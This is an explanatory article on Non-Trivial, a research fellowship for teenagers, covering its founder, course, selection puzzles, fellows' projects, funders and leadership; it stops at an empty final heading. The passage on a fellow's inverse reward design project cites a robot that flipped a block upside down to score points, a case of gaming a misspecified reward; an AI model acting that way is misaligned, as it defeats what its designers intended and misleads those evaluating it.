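# Non-Trivial, the research fellowship for teenagers founded by Peter McIntyre

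## Peter McIntyre and the online course of 2022

Non-Trivial runs free online research programmes for academically strong teenagers, roughly 14 to 20 years old, who have not yet started university. Participants begin with a four-week introduction to research. A smaller group then joins an eight-week fellowship to work on projects of their choice with a mentor's help. Past fellows have forecast dengue outbreaks and drafted policy on the security of AI companies. Peter McIntyre, a former careers adviser, founded the organisation in London in 2022. Jonah Boucher, a former high school teacher, now leads it, and McIntyre is an adviser. Non-Trivial and Leaf explained in 2026 that Non-Trivial now operates under Leaf Inc., a US charity that also runs online courses for teenagers.

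McIntyre came to the project from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare charities by what each achieves per dollar, and they compare careers in much the same way. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a career, publishes research and gives advice on choosing a career that does good, mainly to university students and graduates. Many people in the movement put particular weight on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. In a job advertisement, Non-Trivial (2023) described the world's most pressing problems as "existential risks like advanced AI".

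On his site, McIntyre writes that he co-founded Effective Altruism Australia while at medical school there, and that it has raised more than $10 million for charities helping the global poor. He then spent "the better part of 5 years" at 80,000 Hours, where he set up the one-to-one advising, the job board and some workshops that no longer run. Partway through, he left to help set up and run operations at Alameda Research, then a start-up trading firm. He rejoined 80,000 Hours in 2018 and stayed until early 2021. He also created Conceptually, a website and weekly email that explains one useful concept at a time, and wrote most of its entries. He puts its readership at more than 500,000, though he says some of them may be bots.

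### Why teenagers

McIntyre's own education gave him a reason to encourage others to start young. According to the course listing for *How to (actually) change the world*, he came across effective altruism as a medical student and decided that he could do good on a larger scale outside the clinic. By then he had spent seven years studying to be a doctor, and he made the course so that other people could avoid the same mistake.

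In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial wrote that it wants to reach people before they face "option-constraining decisions, like what to study at university". McIntyre also argued that some very large problems have few people working on them, and that a newcomer probably adds more there than in a crowded field. A 16-year-old who hears of such a problem can still choose a degree that leads towards it, while a 25-year-old doctor would usually find it very hard or impossible to change course.

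An obvious drawback of recruiting teenagers is that most 16-year-olds are years away from being able to do anything about a pandemic, and a lot can happen in those years. In a forum post, *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck (2020) tried to estimate how much the delay matters. If good work loses 10% of its value for each year it is delayed, recruiting a student starting American high school is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much as recruiting one starting university, who is four years older. Buck thought that lower costs might make up the difference, since the value per dollar would be about the same if the younger student were 35% cheaper to recruit.

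The result depends heavily on the 10% annual rate. At 20% a year, only 41% of the value is left after four years, and recruiting teenagers would have to be almost 60% cheaper to break even. The higher rate, or an even higher one, is probably more appropriate for anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon. A month before McIntyre's launch, Leong (2022) warned in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* that movement-building does much less good when timelines are short. But many of Non-Trivial's participants are 17 or 18, so their wait is one or two years longer than a first-year student's, rather than four.

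Buck's calculation also leaves out people who lose interest along the way. Peter Hurford, replying to Buck, thought this was one of the hardest parts of the work, because a high school recruit has four years of university in which to drift away before having any direct impact. He added that good students tend to want authority figures to like them and may endorse EA ideas, even enthusiastically, without holding them very firmly. An organiser would then overestimate how well things were going. In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey objected on similar grounds to any outreach to people under 20 and said it also felt like targeting the naive, though he admitted he would have gained a lot from hearing about EA in his teens.

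Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted that effective altruists had much to tell school pupils. He thought common advice, such as keeping options open with quantitative subjects, was already good and widely known, whereas an adult choosing a cause or a charity could do over 100 times better by their own values. Another commenter replied with a list of things worth telling teenagers, ending with the point that one extra doctor makes little difference, which might save some of them a six-year degree. Todd responded that most of this advice was already out there, "except the last one". That exception is almost exactly McIntyre's own case. His argument looks strongest for someone about to commit to a long, narrow training, and much weaker for a pupil who would have studied mathematics anyway.

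The track record by 2022 wasn't encouraging. Students for High-Impact Charity, a project for pupils of about 16 to 18, gave 106 workshops to 2,580 participants within a year, mostly around Vancouver. In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, Bullock and Low reported strong uptake in 2018 but difficulty keeping anyone engaged for long, and they stopped the workshops. Buck thought the workshops were too short and admitted almost anyone, and that university students would have responded no better to them. He recommended selecting strictly for talent and curiosity, then working with people over weeks or months. McIntyre's first product, a set of very short lessons open to anyone with a browser, did neither.

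### The seven lessons

Non-Trivial announced its online course, *How to (actually) change the world*, in July 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion board of the effective altruism movement. The team had built it in about two months, on its own software, with money from two funders close to the movement, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Each lesson took 5 to 10 minutes and mixed text with quizzes, footnotes and "nerdy asides". McIntyre described the course as a beta version and asked for criticism, preferably harsh.

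McIntyre explained how his course differed from what already existed. 80,000 Hours offered far more material, all of it about career decisions and much of it written for readers who already knew the ideas. He wanted something shorter and more interactive for talented teenagers. The movement also ran introductory "fellowships", which are discussion courses lasting several weeks. McIntyre conceded that his course had no community component, which some people consider one of the most valuable parts of those groups. He saw it as a taster for anyone not yet ready to sign up for a fellowship.

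The opening lesson, "You can save lives without medical training", was mostly about what a person can achieve by donating. The next two were "How not to throw away your best shot" and "Most attempts to help don't work". Two other lessons were "We radically improved the world, and could again", on history, and "Identifying and tackling prejudice", on bias.

"Real impact isn't replaceable" introduced counterfactual reasoning, the habit of asking what would have happened anyway. A learner's *Non Trivial Course Notes* record the example of two soup kitchens, one full of volunteers and the other so short of them that one more person might decide whether it opens. The same hours do more good at the second. The learner wasn't wholly persuaded, objecting that if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would become a doctor, but acknowledged that a shortage of doctors would then make medicine a high-impact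 choice again.

The last lesson, "Making decisions under uncertainty", covered expected value, which effective altruists use to compare actions with uncertain results. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Conceptually's *Expected Value* describes a drug that gives an extra year of healthy life in 60% of cases and does nothing in the other 40%. Its expected value is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6 years per patient. EA Forum's *Expected value* describes a drug that adds two years in 40% of cases and takes away half a year in the other 60%, so its expected value is (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5 years. If the two cost the same, the first is the better buy, even though the second can add more years.

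In the same month as the launch, the EA Handbook (2022), a collection of readings on the movement's ideas, linked to McIntyre's lesson in *Expected Value* as its text on the subject. A reader, John Walker, pointed out that the lesson defined expected value as the likelihood of an option times its value, with no sum over outcomes. A pupil who applied that definition to the second drug might multiply 0.4 by 2, get 0.8 years, and choose the wrong drug.

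Expected value can lead people astray even when they use the right formula. The learner's notes include the case of a stranger who promises $100 million and is 99.99% likely to be lying. The promise still has an expected value of $10,000, so someone who strictly followed the calculation should pay up to that much for it. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* is cautious about explicit estimates because errors in the model, or factors left out of it, can make them wildly optimistic. The organisation mostly relies on rules of thumb instead, such as how important, neglected and tractable a problem is.

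### What forum readers made of it

The announcement drew 48 comments, most of them friendly. The longest argument was about tone. One commenter, recalling being a teenager interested in these ideas, said the site's colourful, cute style would have been off-putting after the age of about 15, because bright teenagers would rather read what adults read. Others disagreed, saying that many products for adults look the same. McIntyre replied that he tried to keep the word "teenager" off the site and wrote as if for himself at his current age, but without the background knowledge. Nobody had raised the complaint in his user interviews, but he was "not at all sure" that he had the tone right.

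The quizzes annoyed some of the same people. The first question was simple arithmetic, and later ones were yes-or-no questions such as whether the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, is likely to be helping the world. McIntyre accepted that the opening question might be too easy. He was weighing an early success that would keep people going against a harder problem that might make them curious. Another commenter disliked having to take quizzes because compulsory tests make the learner think "these people know better; I'm here to be judged". McIntyre answered that quizzes were "by far" the most popular feature among the users he interviewed, and that anyone could skip one by entering a dummy answer. He was more worried that the later lessons did not build on the earlier ones.

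It is hard to know how much weight to give this feedback, because most of the critics were adults guessing what their younger selves would have thought, and the people McIntyre interviewed had already chosen to use the site. The one commenter who said she was in high school had taken two of the movement's discussion courses and found them overwhelming. She thought Non-Trivial was "far more accessible and digestible". The site's sign-in requirement put off at least one reader entirely. When asked whether he had tested its effect, McIntyre said there hadn't been enough traffic to test anything.

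Another criticism concerned earning to give, the practice of taking or keeping a job to donate part of the pay. Near the top of the first lesson, users read that they could do "a heroic amount of good through earning to give in any job". In a long comment, one critic complained that this gave teenagers an answer when they might prefer to do something more direct, and gave them little reason to explore. McIntyre did not reply on the thread. The critic had stopped after two lessons, and the announcement did list career choice among the course's main ideas. But McIntyre had not yet written the lessons specifically about careers, so the course as it stood in July 2022 covered donating much better than choosing a job.

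Readers also commented on the pitch. It contrasted cancer, which many clever people already work on, with engineered pandemics and "safely governing advanced AI systems", which far fewer work on. AI governance was therefore one of Non-Trivial's examples of a neglected problem from the beginning, though none of the seven lessons was about it. A reader thought it would be gentler to ask people to imagine being one of the first to notice that cancer is a problem. McIntyre liked this and promised to use something similar. Another commenter then warned that, without more support, the new framing could "(rightly) sound epistemically fishy". Cults and scams also claim to have rare and important knowledge, so the site would need to explain why anyone should be confident about problems that the public ignores or doubts. That seems right, especially for an audience of 15-year-olds.

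McIntyre had written that whether he continued with the platform would depend most on whether enough people wanted to use it. Five months later he launched the fellowship. In his announcement, *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, he told readers of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum that applicants needed no EA background, and that interest in working on a project that could improve the world counted for more than having already learned a lot about EA. The forum's editors updated their encyclopedia entry on Non-Trivial to match. They had first described it as a provider of career advice to students, then as a platform introducing teenagers to EA ideas, and now described it as a fellowship that helps teenagers start their own projects. A later visitor to the July thread noticed that the course was gone from the programme page and asked whether there was a reason, but nobody answered.

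## How the fellowship selects and teaches, and how much of it concerns AI

The fellowship McIntyre launched in December 2022 was much closer than the old course to what Buck had recommended. Fellows would work online for eight weeks on a research, policy or entrepreneurial project. Each would receive a $500 scholarship, and the best projects would share up to $30,000 in prizes. McIntyre invited students from all over the world but expected to fill the first cohort from the EU and the UK.

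### From one programme to three

Non-Trivial changed its prizes and scholarships several times. *Non-trivial Fellowship Program 2024 ($15,000 grant award)* (Ogar, 2024) lists that year's prizes as one of $15,000, two of $5,000 and five of $1,000, again totalling $30,000. By July 2025, each fellow's scholarship had risen to $2,000, according to the EA Forum. Non-Trivial advertised scholarships of up to $10,000 for its 2026 programmes. *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* (Boucher, 2026) lists that amount for several winners, along with eight additional awards for work on particular topics.

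Non-Trivial also created an introductory programme that comes before the fellowship and an advanced one above it. In 2024, 420 people completed the first, then called the Finalist Program, which became the four-week Research Foundations Program in 2025. Fellows now come from its participants. A twelve-week Research Scholars Program for the strongest students ran from August to November 2025. Borderless' *Research Scholars Program*, an entry in an online directory for students, describes at least ten hours of work a week with a leading researcher, from the first idea to the finished paper. For 2025, Non-Trivial planned for 800 foundations participants, 150 fellows and 12 scholars, or 500, 50 and 6 on its smallest budget.

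Applications greatly outnumbered places from the start. McIntyre's job advertisement *Two positions at Non-Trivial* (2023) reports more than 25,000 applications by October 2023, less than a year after the launch. By the end of 2024 there had been over 35,000, and about 300 people had completed the fellowship, fewer than one applicant in a hundred. The rate depends on what counts as an application, since the first step of the form is to enter an email address and some people presumably get little further.

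The fellowship grew much less than McIntyre had hoped. In the advertisement, he said he wanted room for 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024. The target for 2024 itself was 350, but only 132 people finished, down from 161 in 2023. The fellowship had plenty of applicants, with more than 10,000 that year. Non-Trivial said it cancelled two of its three planned cohorts to make more progress on hiring, but it missed its hiring targets too.

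### Brainteasers and puzzles

Applicants spend about 25 minutes on brainteasers from philosophy and mathematics and about 20 on harder puzzles, including some on probability and game theory. In 2024, those who did well went on to a video interview about the world's most pressing problems, their career plans and any project ideas they had. Non-Trivial told them they did not need to prepare. It was looking for curiosity, critical thinking and "world-changing ambitions", though by 2025 it asked only for a "drive to make a difference".

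After Non-Trivial turned him down, Manolidis (2025) described three of the brainteasers in *Non-Trivial Questions*. For one, applicants had to write a text of up to 140 characters that a human reviewer would recognise as human and an AI reviewer would classify as AI-generated. Another was set in 2045, when scientists can copy a human brain into a computer. A runaway trolley is about to kill a worker, and the applicant can divert it into a data centre that houses these copies. Applicants had to say how many copies there would have to be before they would let the worker die to save the copies.

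The third, "Racing to the brink", was a game for five players. Each submits a number x, and if S is the sum of all five numbers, each player's score is

x × (50 − S)

Picking a bigger number gives a player a larger share but shrinks the total that everyone shares. If all five pick the same number, they do best with 5, which gives each of them 125 points. But a player who expects the other four to pick 5 can do better by picking 15, which scores 15 × (50 − 35) = 225 and cuts the others to 75 each. If everyone reasons like this, all five end up picking about 8.3, where nobody gains by changing their own number, and each scores only about 69.

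Manolidis first chose 5, as the altruistic answer. He then averaged over every total the others might submit, including negative ones, and switched to the result, 25, because he thought this showed more mathematical ability. If the other four had picked 5, his 25 would have earned him the same 125 points as if he had also picked 5, but left them with 25 each. If all five had picked 25, each would have scored −1,875. The question suits a programme about doing good because it separates being clever from thinking about what other people will do.

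A reader of McIntyre's announcement described the test as "essentially an IQ test heavy on English vocab and probability theory". The reader pointed out that questions on synonyms were far easier for native English speakers, an odd choice for a cohort drawn largely from the EU. The site also showed applicants their results at the end, and the reader worried that a low score would make some teenagers feel inadequate. McIntyre did not reply on the thread.

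Non-Trivial has since put more weight on the puzzles. It thought it should have tried to attract more top scorers in 2024, and it aimed to raise their number from 53 to 100 in 2025. It had also set up partnerships with competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. The 2024 fellows who reported a score on the SAT, the American university admissions test, averaged 1558, slightly above the 1550 that Non-Trivial gives for Harvard. About 46% of the fellows it admitted were female, non-binary or another gender, and about 14% were Black, Hispanic, Native American or from another group outside its white and Asian categories. Because the entrants are so strong, it is hard to tell how much the programme contributes to their later success.

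### From worksheets to Demo Day

According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, participants spend the four introductory weeks filling in a weekly worksheet, talking on Discord and joining introductory calls. In the worksheets, they examine their own values, then compare global problems, then plan a career. Ranking problems against each other is the central exercise of effective altruism. Those who finish receive a certificate and a free book.

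Fellows work on one project, alone or in a team, and each gets individual help from a facilitator. According to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, fellows first find a project, study the problem behind it in depth and refine the idea. They then build a proof of concept, a small version that shows whether the idea can work, and improve it repeatedly until they present it at Demo Day.

In an October 2023 forum post, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, the 2023 fellow Panagiotis Liampas gave an unusually full account of how he chose his research. He began with the problem of AI alignment, which he described as creating AI that is safe to use and will not turn against humans. He considered it important because estimates of the chance that AI eliminates humanity ranged from 0.5% to 50%, and neglected because only about 400 people were working on it. He then compared several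 technical approaches and settled on two that he could test in a simulation on his own computer.

Liampas followed the post with a longer paper of the same name (Liampas, 2023), in which he thanks McIntyre and the fellowship for leading him "to be intrigued by AI Alignment" and for helping him come up with and refine the idea. A first-page note also credits McIntyre with guiding and advising him.

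### Teaching a robot to be careful

Liampas's project concerned reward functions, the rules that give an AI system points for what it does. The system learns to collect as many points as it can, so if the rule is slightly wrong, it may learn something nobody wanted. In one experiment that Liampas describes, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's base. The robot instead flipped the red block upside down, which also raised its base.

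One existing method, inverse reward design, treats the programmer's rule as a clue to what the programmer meant. The computer calculates how likely each of many candidate rules is to be the intended one. In active inverse reward design, a person also looks at a handful of candidate rules and picks the one that produces the best behaviour, and the computer updates its probabilities. But both methods learn from a single training environment. If that environment had no water, the robot can't learn from it whether to drive through a pond.

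Liampas changed the method so that the computer keeps learning after training. It collects new environments in batches, asks the same question in every environment of a batch, and carries what it has learned into the next one. He also made the robot cautious while it is still unsure. Before the robot moves, the computer draws a sample of candidate rules and calculates how many points each would give for a square on the map. In the version that worked best, the square's score is

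average reward − c × variance

The variance measures how much the rules' scores for a square differ, and c sets how heavily the robot penalizes that difference. Suppose a plain square is worth 4, 4 and 4 points under three candidate rules, and a risky square is worth 10, 10 and −5. The risky square has the higher average, 5 against 4, but its variance is 50. With c = 1, it scores 5 − 50 = −45, so the robot takes the plain square, which scores 4.

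Liampas tested this on a simulated robot in a 12-by-12 grid. Active inverse reward design needed about 50 answers to come close to ideal behaviour, and it never fully identified the right rule. His version found the rule after 30 answers in its basic form, and after 10 when each batch held ten environments. When he kept adding features that the robot had never met, his version needed about 40 answers. In that test, while the robot was still very unsure, rewards varied about half as much on its cautious routes as on routes planned without caution.

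A program that already knew the right rule answered these questions instead of a person, and Liampas acknowledged that a real person would find the comparisons much harder. His robot could also be too cautious, staying near the start because everywhere else looked uncertain. He built on the code for the earlier method, which its lead author, Sören Mindermann, gave him. The result is a small extension of published work, tested on a toy problem, but it is serious research for someone who had not started university.

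### How common AI projects are

The EA Forum's page on Non-Trivial lists six projects by fellows, published between September 2023 and February 2024, and three of them, including Liampas's, are about AI. The other two AI projects are a proposal for dealing with misalignment in language models and the prize-winning policy on AI company security. The remaining three projects are about where to build bunkers for survivors of a nuclear war, whether quantum computing could reduce existential risk, and how to measure "scout mindset", a willingness to see things as they are rather than as one wishes they were.

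Non-Trivial's review of 2024, by contrast, lists seven projects, on subjects such as dengue, climate change, epidemics and Alzheimer's disease, and none is about the risks or governance of AI. Neither list is a fair sample. Fellows who post on the EA Forum have probably adopted the movement's priorities more than most, and Non-Trivial picked its seven examples for a post that asked for donations. The forum's list also covers only six projects, though there have been roughly 300 fellows. The overall share of AI projects could easily be well below half.

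Non-Trivial stated its priorities more clearly in 2023. McIntyre's advertisement that October called existential risks the most pressing problems and named AI safety and biosecurity among the "focus areas". Fellows could already compete for a separate prize called the AI Governance Grand Challenge. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial*, which records a grant made the same month, places the fellowship under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. By July 2025 Non-Trivial described its mission as building a global community of young people who solve the world's most pressing problems, but no longer said which problems those were.

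AI is still prominent in the programme. Two of the four guest speakers whom fellows could question in 2024 had worked on AI: Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Matt Clifford, who helped organise the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The other two were Rachel Glennerster, a development economist, and Peter Singer, a philosopher. In 2026, four of the eight sponsors of topic awards worked mainly on AI: METR, which evaluates AI models; MATS and BlueDot, which train people for work on AI safety; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Of the other four, two worked on animal welfare, one worked on biosecurity, and the last was 80,000 Hours. AI is probably the most common subject, but a fellow can complete the programme without working on it.

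### The worry about influence

Buck listed as one advantage of reaching people at school that they might be "easier to convert", because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. Several readers disliked the word "convert". One thought it especially dangerous to use about high schoolers, given the cults and near-cults that had arisen in communities close to effective altruism. Buck replied that it was standard marketing language. Whatever the wording, if teenagers are easier to persuade because they are worse at judging who is knowledgeable, they are also easier to persuade of things that are wrong.

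Critics outside effective altruism suspect that the movement steers its recruits deliberately. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* takes up an argument by Gleiberman that the movement attracts people with uncontroversial causes, such as saving lives in poor countries, and then turns their attention to existential risk. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes wealthy philanthropists recruiting students at elite universities to work on dangers from AI. It puts Open Philanthropy's spending on this talent pipeline at nearly half a billion dollars. Open Philanthropy was also Non-Trivial's main backer at the time.

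Some of Non-Trivial's early publicity fits the suspicion of a bait-and-switch. Four months after McIntyre's advertisement for staff had stressed existential risks, Ogar's listing for applicants referred to "crucial social issues" and mentioned neither AI nor effective altruism. But McIntyre's original pitch in 2022 had openly used AI governance as an example, and the AI prize was public. Many fellows also ended up working on subjects like dengue, so a bait-and-switch, if there was one, was not very effective. The more plausible worry is that mentors, speakers and prizes mostly nudge fellows in the same direction.

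Arjun describes roughly this fear in *The Road You Might Want To Take*, a post that names Leaf and Non-Trivial as the most prominent programmes of this kind. He came across effective altruism while struggling with what to do after school. A community of people doing something important seemed like a "no-brainer", and he quickly made it part of his identity. He wishes people had described the worldview to him rather than prescribed it, which he thinks would have been better for his mental health. He also thinks discussions of AI safety probably did more damage than the movement's general ideas. He dislikes the mystique around some well-known figures too, which seems relevant to a programme that advertises its famous speakers.

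Arjun calls his evidence anecdotal, and it concerns the movement rather than anything that happened at Non-Trivial. But Buck had similar concerns. He thought younger people might be more vulnerable to the disorientation some people feel when they think about AI risk. He also worried that they would give up intellectual hobbies, such as doing mathematics for fun, to concentrate on whatever seemed most important. Boucher replied to Arjun that he and his colleagues were "definitely thinking about these topics" and offered to talk.

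Non-Trivial had taken up the problem in 2024, when it reviewed participants' "intellectual autonomy", meaning whether they were forming their own views of the ideas they met, particularly those associated with effective altruism. After the review it rewrote the worksheets and the curriculum, added more criticism of effective altruism, and held events and Discord discussions on that criticism. It also made the prize rubric cause-agnostic, so that judges would not favour a project on AI over one on, say, malaria. For 2025 its main measure of progress was how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research."

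These changes are sensible, and the new rubric is probably the most useful, because teenagers competing for thousands of dollars will notice what wins. But the 2026 topic awards partly undo its effect. A fellow with a good project on AI or animal welfare now has a chance at an extra award, while none of the sponsors specialises in climate change, dengue or Alzheimer's disease. The survey question is also weak, since people who had been skilfully steered would feel they had chosen freely. It would be more informative to ask applicants which problems they care about before the programme and again at the end, and publish how many moved towards AI.

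Conventional safeguarding matters too. A commenter on Buck's post brought up ESPR, a summer camp on rationality for high school students, which had let in a helper who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run the camp, said it did not believe he had harmed any students. Non-Trivial runs its programmes online, which removes the dangers of a residential camp but leaves those of private messages and individual mentoring. In 2024 it completed new risk assessments, updated its old ones and had lawyers review them.

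After the foundations programme of February and March 2026, Non-Trivial said it had received no reports of harm related to content, ideology or interpersonal dynamics through either its feedback form or its anonymous form. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious mistreatment, but much weaker evidence about influence. A teenager who is adopting a worldview too quickly is unlikely to report it as harm at the time, and Arjun reached his conclusions only in retrospect.

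## Funders and leaders, 2022 to 2026

For its first three years, Non-Trivial relied mostly on grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, which studies charities and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Non-Trivial, worth about $3.5 million in all. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

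| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | about $1,005,000 | General support |
| May 2023 | $315,894 | Fellowship |
| October 2023 | about $1,264,691 | Fellowship |
| April 2025 | $916,374 over two years | Exit grant |

Open Philanthropy recommended the first grant, of a million dollars, for "Non-Trivial Pursuits", the name under which McIntyre first raised money. That was a lot for a team whose only product was a beta version of seven short lessons, and much of it presumably went on the fellowship that followed. Open Philanthropy classed the second grant (*Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program*, 2023) and the third as building a community to work on global catastrophic risks. It was paying for people who might work on such risks later, so it probably valued a fellow's dengue forecast mainly as practice.

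### The FTX money

Non-Trivial's other early backer, the Future Fund, gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. An early version of the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on Non-Trivial puts the Future Fund's contribution at $1 million by July 2022, citing the fund's own list of grants. An editor later added Open Philanthropy as a second donor but left the total at $1 million, which can't be right because Open Philanthropy's grant alone was slightly larger. Most likely each gave about $1 million.

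FTX collapsed in November 2022, a month before McIntyre launched the fellowship, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. McIntyre had left Alameda Research, FTX's sister company, by 2018, before FTX existed. No available source shows how much of the Future Fund's grant Non-Trivial had received before the collapse, or whether any of it went back to FTX's creditors.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, acted as Non-Trivial's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor legally houses a project so that it can take donations and employ people without registering as a charity. Effective Ventures did the same for 80,000 Hours and several other organisations in the effective altruism movement, and it could sponsor visas for staff whom Non-Trivial hired from abroad.

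In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its two charities, one American and one British, had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the Future Fund paid Non-Trivial through Effective Ventures that year, its grant was part of this sum, but the announcement gives no breakdown by project. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had pointed to a court filing in which the American charity agreed to return about $22.5 million. That leaves about $4.2 million for the British charity, which is more likely to have handled a grant to a London team. Non-Trivial probably did not have to repay anything from its other donations, since Effective Ventures used only money that came from FTX or that the original donors had agreed to put towards the settlement.

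A law firm that Effective Ventures hired to investigate found no evidence that the organization's staff or project leaders had known about the fraud. But Effective Ventures decided that all its projects should become independent, which it expected to take one or two years. Effective Ventures UK's *Trustees' Report* (2025) anticipates that the British charity will close in 2026 or later. Non-Trivial still named Effective Ventures as its sponsor in the summer of 2024, so it had to look for a new legal home at about the time it lost its main funder.

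### Good Ventures withdraws

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was no reflection on the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes, but Non-Trivial identified high school programmes as one of them in its review of 2024, published that December.

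Non-Trivial doesn't seem to have expected this. Good Ventures said in June that it had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. Yet that summer, Non-Trivial (2024) was advertising for a head of outreach to help it support more than 1,000 teenagers and oversee at least £100,000 in grants to partners. In December it called its funding gap "unexpected". Either Good Ventures had not yet told Non-Trivial in June, or it decided after June to stop funding high school programmes.

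Non-Trivial's funding gap was about $360,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026. The 2025 money would have paid for another 100 fellows, at $3,600 each, and brought the fellowship back to its 2024 capacity. The 2026 gap was more serious because it was for core operations, which Non-Trivial otherwise had money for only through most of 2025. It wanted early pledges so that it could keep its staff.

Non-Trivial's fundraising appeal quoted its lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who thought it was "filling what is currently a pretty neglected niche". The grantmaker added that Open Philanthropy estimated Non-Trivial was cost-effective enough to meet its bar for this kind of outreach. Non-Trivial chose the quotation to raise money and did not publish the figures behind the estimates. Still, grantmakers have little to gain from praising a project their main donor has just dropped, and the praise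 is consistent with Good Ventures' statement that it was leaving some good opportunities behind.

Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) records the last payment, made in April 2025 to give Non-Trivial time to find another funder. Spread evenly over two years, the payment came to about $458,000 a year, less than half of what Non-Trivial had said it needed for 2026.

Open Philanthropy also recommended an exit grant of $582,000, about a year's funding, for FABRIC, another organisation that runs programmes for young people. The grant was probably part of the same withdrawal, since it came from the same budget, but Open Philanthropy gave no reason and did not mention high schools. Around the same time, it recommended about $866,000 for Pivotal Research, which runs research fellowships for undergraduate and graduate students. So it was still willing to support fellowships on global catastrophic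 risks, at least for people a few years older.

Non-Trivial also asked fellows' parents for money. Its online fundraiser sought $50,000 to support 20 fellows in 2026 and shows $4,260 from five supporters. On the page, Non-Trivial tells parents that their donations will maintain the standards that make the programme valuable, "including for your own child", and mentions how many fellows go on to top universities. This is an odd pitch for a programme about helping other people, though it probably reflects what many parents want from it.

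### A mathematics foundation takes over

Non-Trivial's new main funder, Carina Initiatives, is a foundation that wants to build "a better math talent system" in the United States, so that more children from more communities reach the frontiers of science and technology. Impala's database of grantmakers lists $5.8 million from Carina for the Art of Problem Solving Initiative and $3.4 million for 9 Dots, a community learning centre in California. Carina does not accept unsolicited proposals.

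Carina also gets closely involved with the organisations it supports. Olin College's *Alumna Founds Nonprofit Building Pipeline of Diverse Math Students* describes how Ilana Walder-Biesanz became Carina's entrepreneur in residence in 2023. She founded National Math Stars, which supports mathematically gifted children for ten years, some from the age of about eight. Carina and another fund led a $16.5 million commitment for the nonprofit's first three years.

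Non-Trivial fits this portfolio fairly well because of its mathematical puzzles and links to olympiads, although it recruits worldwide. In its advertisement for a new chief executive that July, Non-Trivial (2025) announced that Carina had committed to paying most of its budget through 2027, "conditional on confidence in the new CEO". The budget was then £600,000 a year (roughly $800,000), so Carina's share would be more than £300,000. The condition gave Carina something close to a veto over McIntyre's successor, which was reasonable because it was about to fund an organisation whose founder was leaving.

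By 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf were calling Carina their "multi-year anchor funder", so Carina was presumably satisfied with the choice. But Non-Trivial had replaced one dominant funder with another. If Carina changes its priorities after 2027, as Good Ventures did in 2024, Non-Trivial will again need a new main funder.

Non-Trivial still described existential risks as the most pressing problems in its summer 2024 advertisement, but had dropped the phrase by that December. The timing makes it less likely that Carina was the reason, since Non-Trivial announced Carina's commitment seven months later. Non-Trivial was publicly looking for money in December and may have wanted to appeal to a wider range of donors. Its review of participants' intellectual autonomy, completed in 2024, is at least as good an explanation.

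### From McIntyre to Boucher

In October 2023, the core team was still only two people, with an office in London and a fellowship budget of about $1 million a year. Stefan Torges joined in 2024 as Head of Fellowship and took over selection and the running of the programme. He had previously co-led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Mary Renaud then became Head of Outreach and Communications, a post Non-Trivial had advertised that summer. She was hired to help the organisation grow, and within months Non-Trivial planned to end 2025 with three core staff, or five if it could raise extra money.

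In July 2025, McIntyre announced that he was moving to AI safety work but intended to stay on the board with Eirin Evjen and Jona Glade. Non-Trivial offered his successor £75,000 to £95,000 a year and set a target of tripling its impact in two years. Candidates would complete a four-hour work sample and then a trial of several days, preferably in London. Torges has also left. Forethought's *Stefan Torges* lists his current post as Head of Strategic Initiatives at the organisation, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

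The new chief executive was Jonah Boucher, whose title on the EA Forum is "CEO @ Non-Trivial". He was already Managing Director of Leaf. He has a master's degree in education from Harvard, taught mathematics and science for five years, and has helped university effective altruism groups. The exact date he took over at Non-Trivial is unclear, but applications closed at the end of August 2025, and he was recruiting judges for Demo Day by summer 2026.

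Boucher lives in Burlington, Vermont. Non-Trivial used to expect even remote staff to visit its London office several times a year. Its 2026 announcements don't mention an office there, so it has probably closed. This makes little difference to fellows, who only met online.

### Joining Leaf

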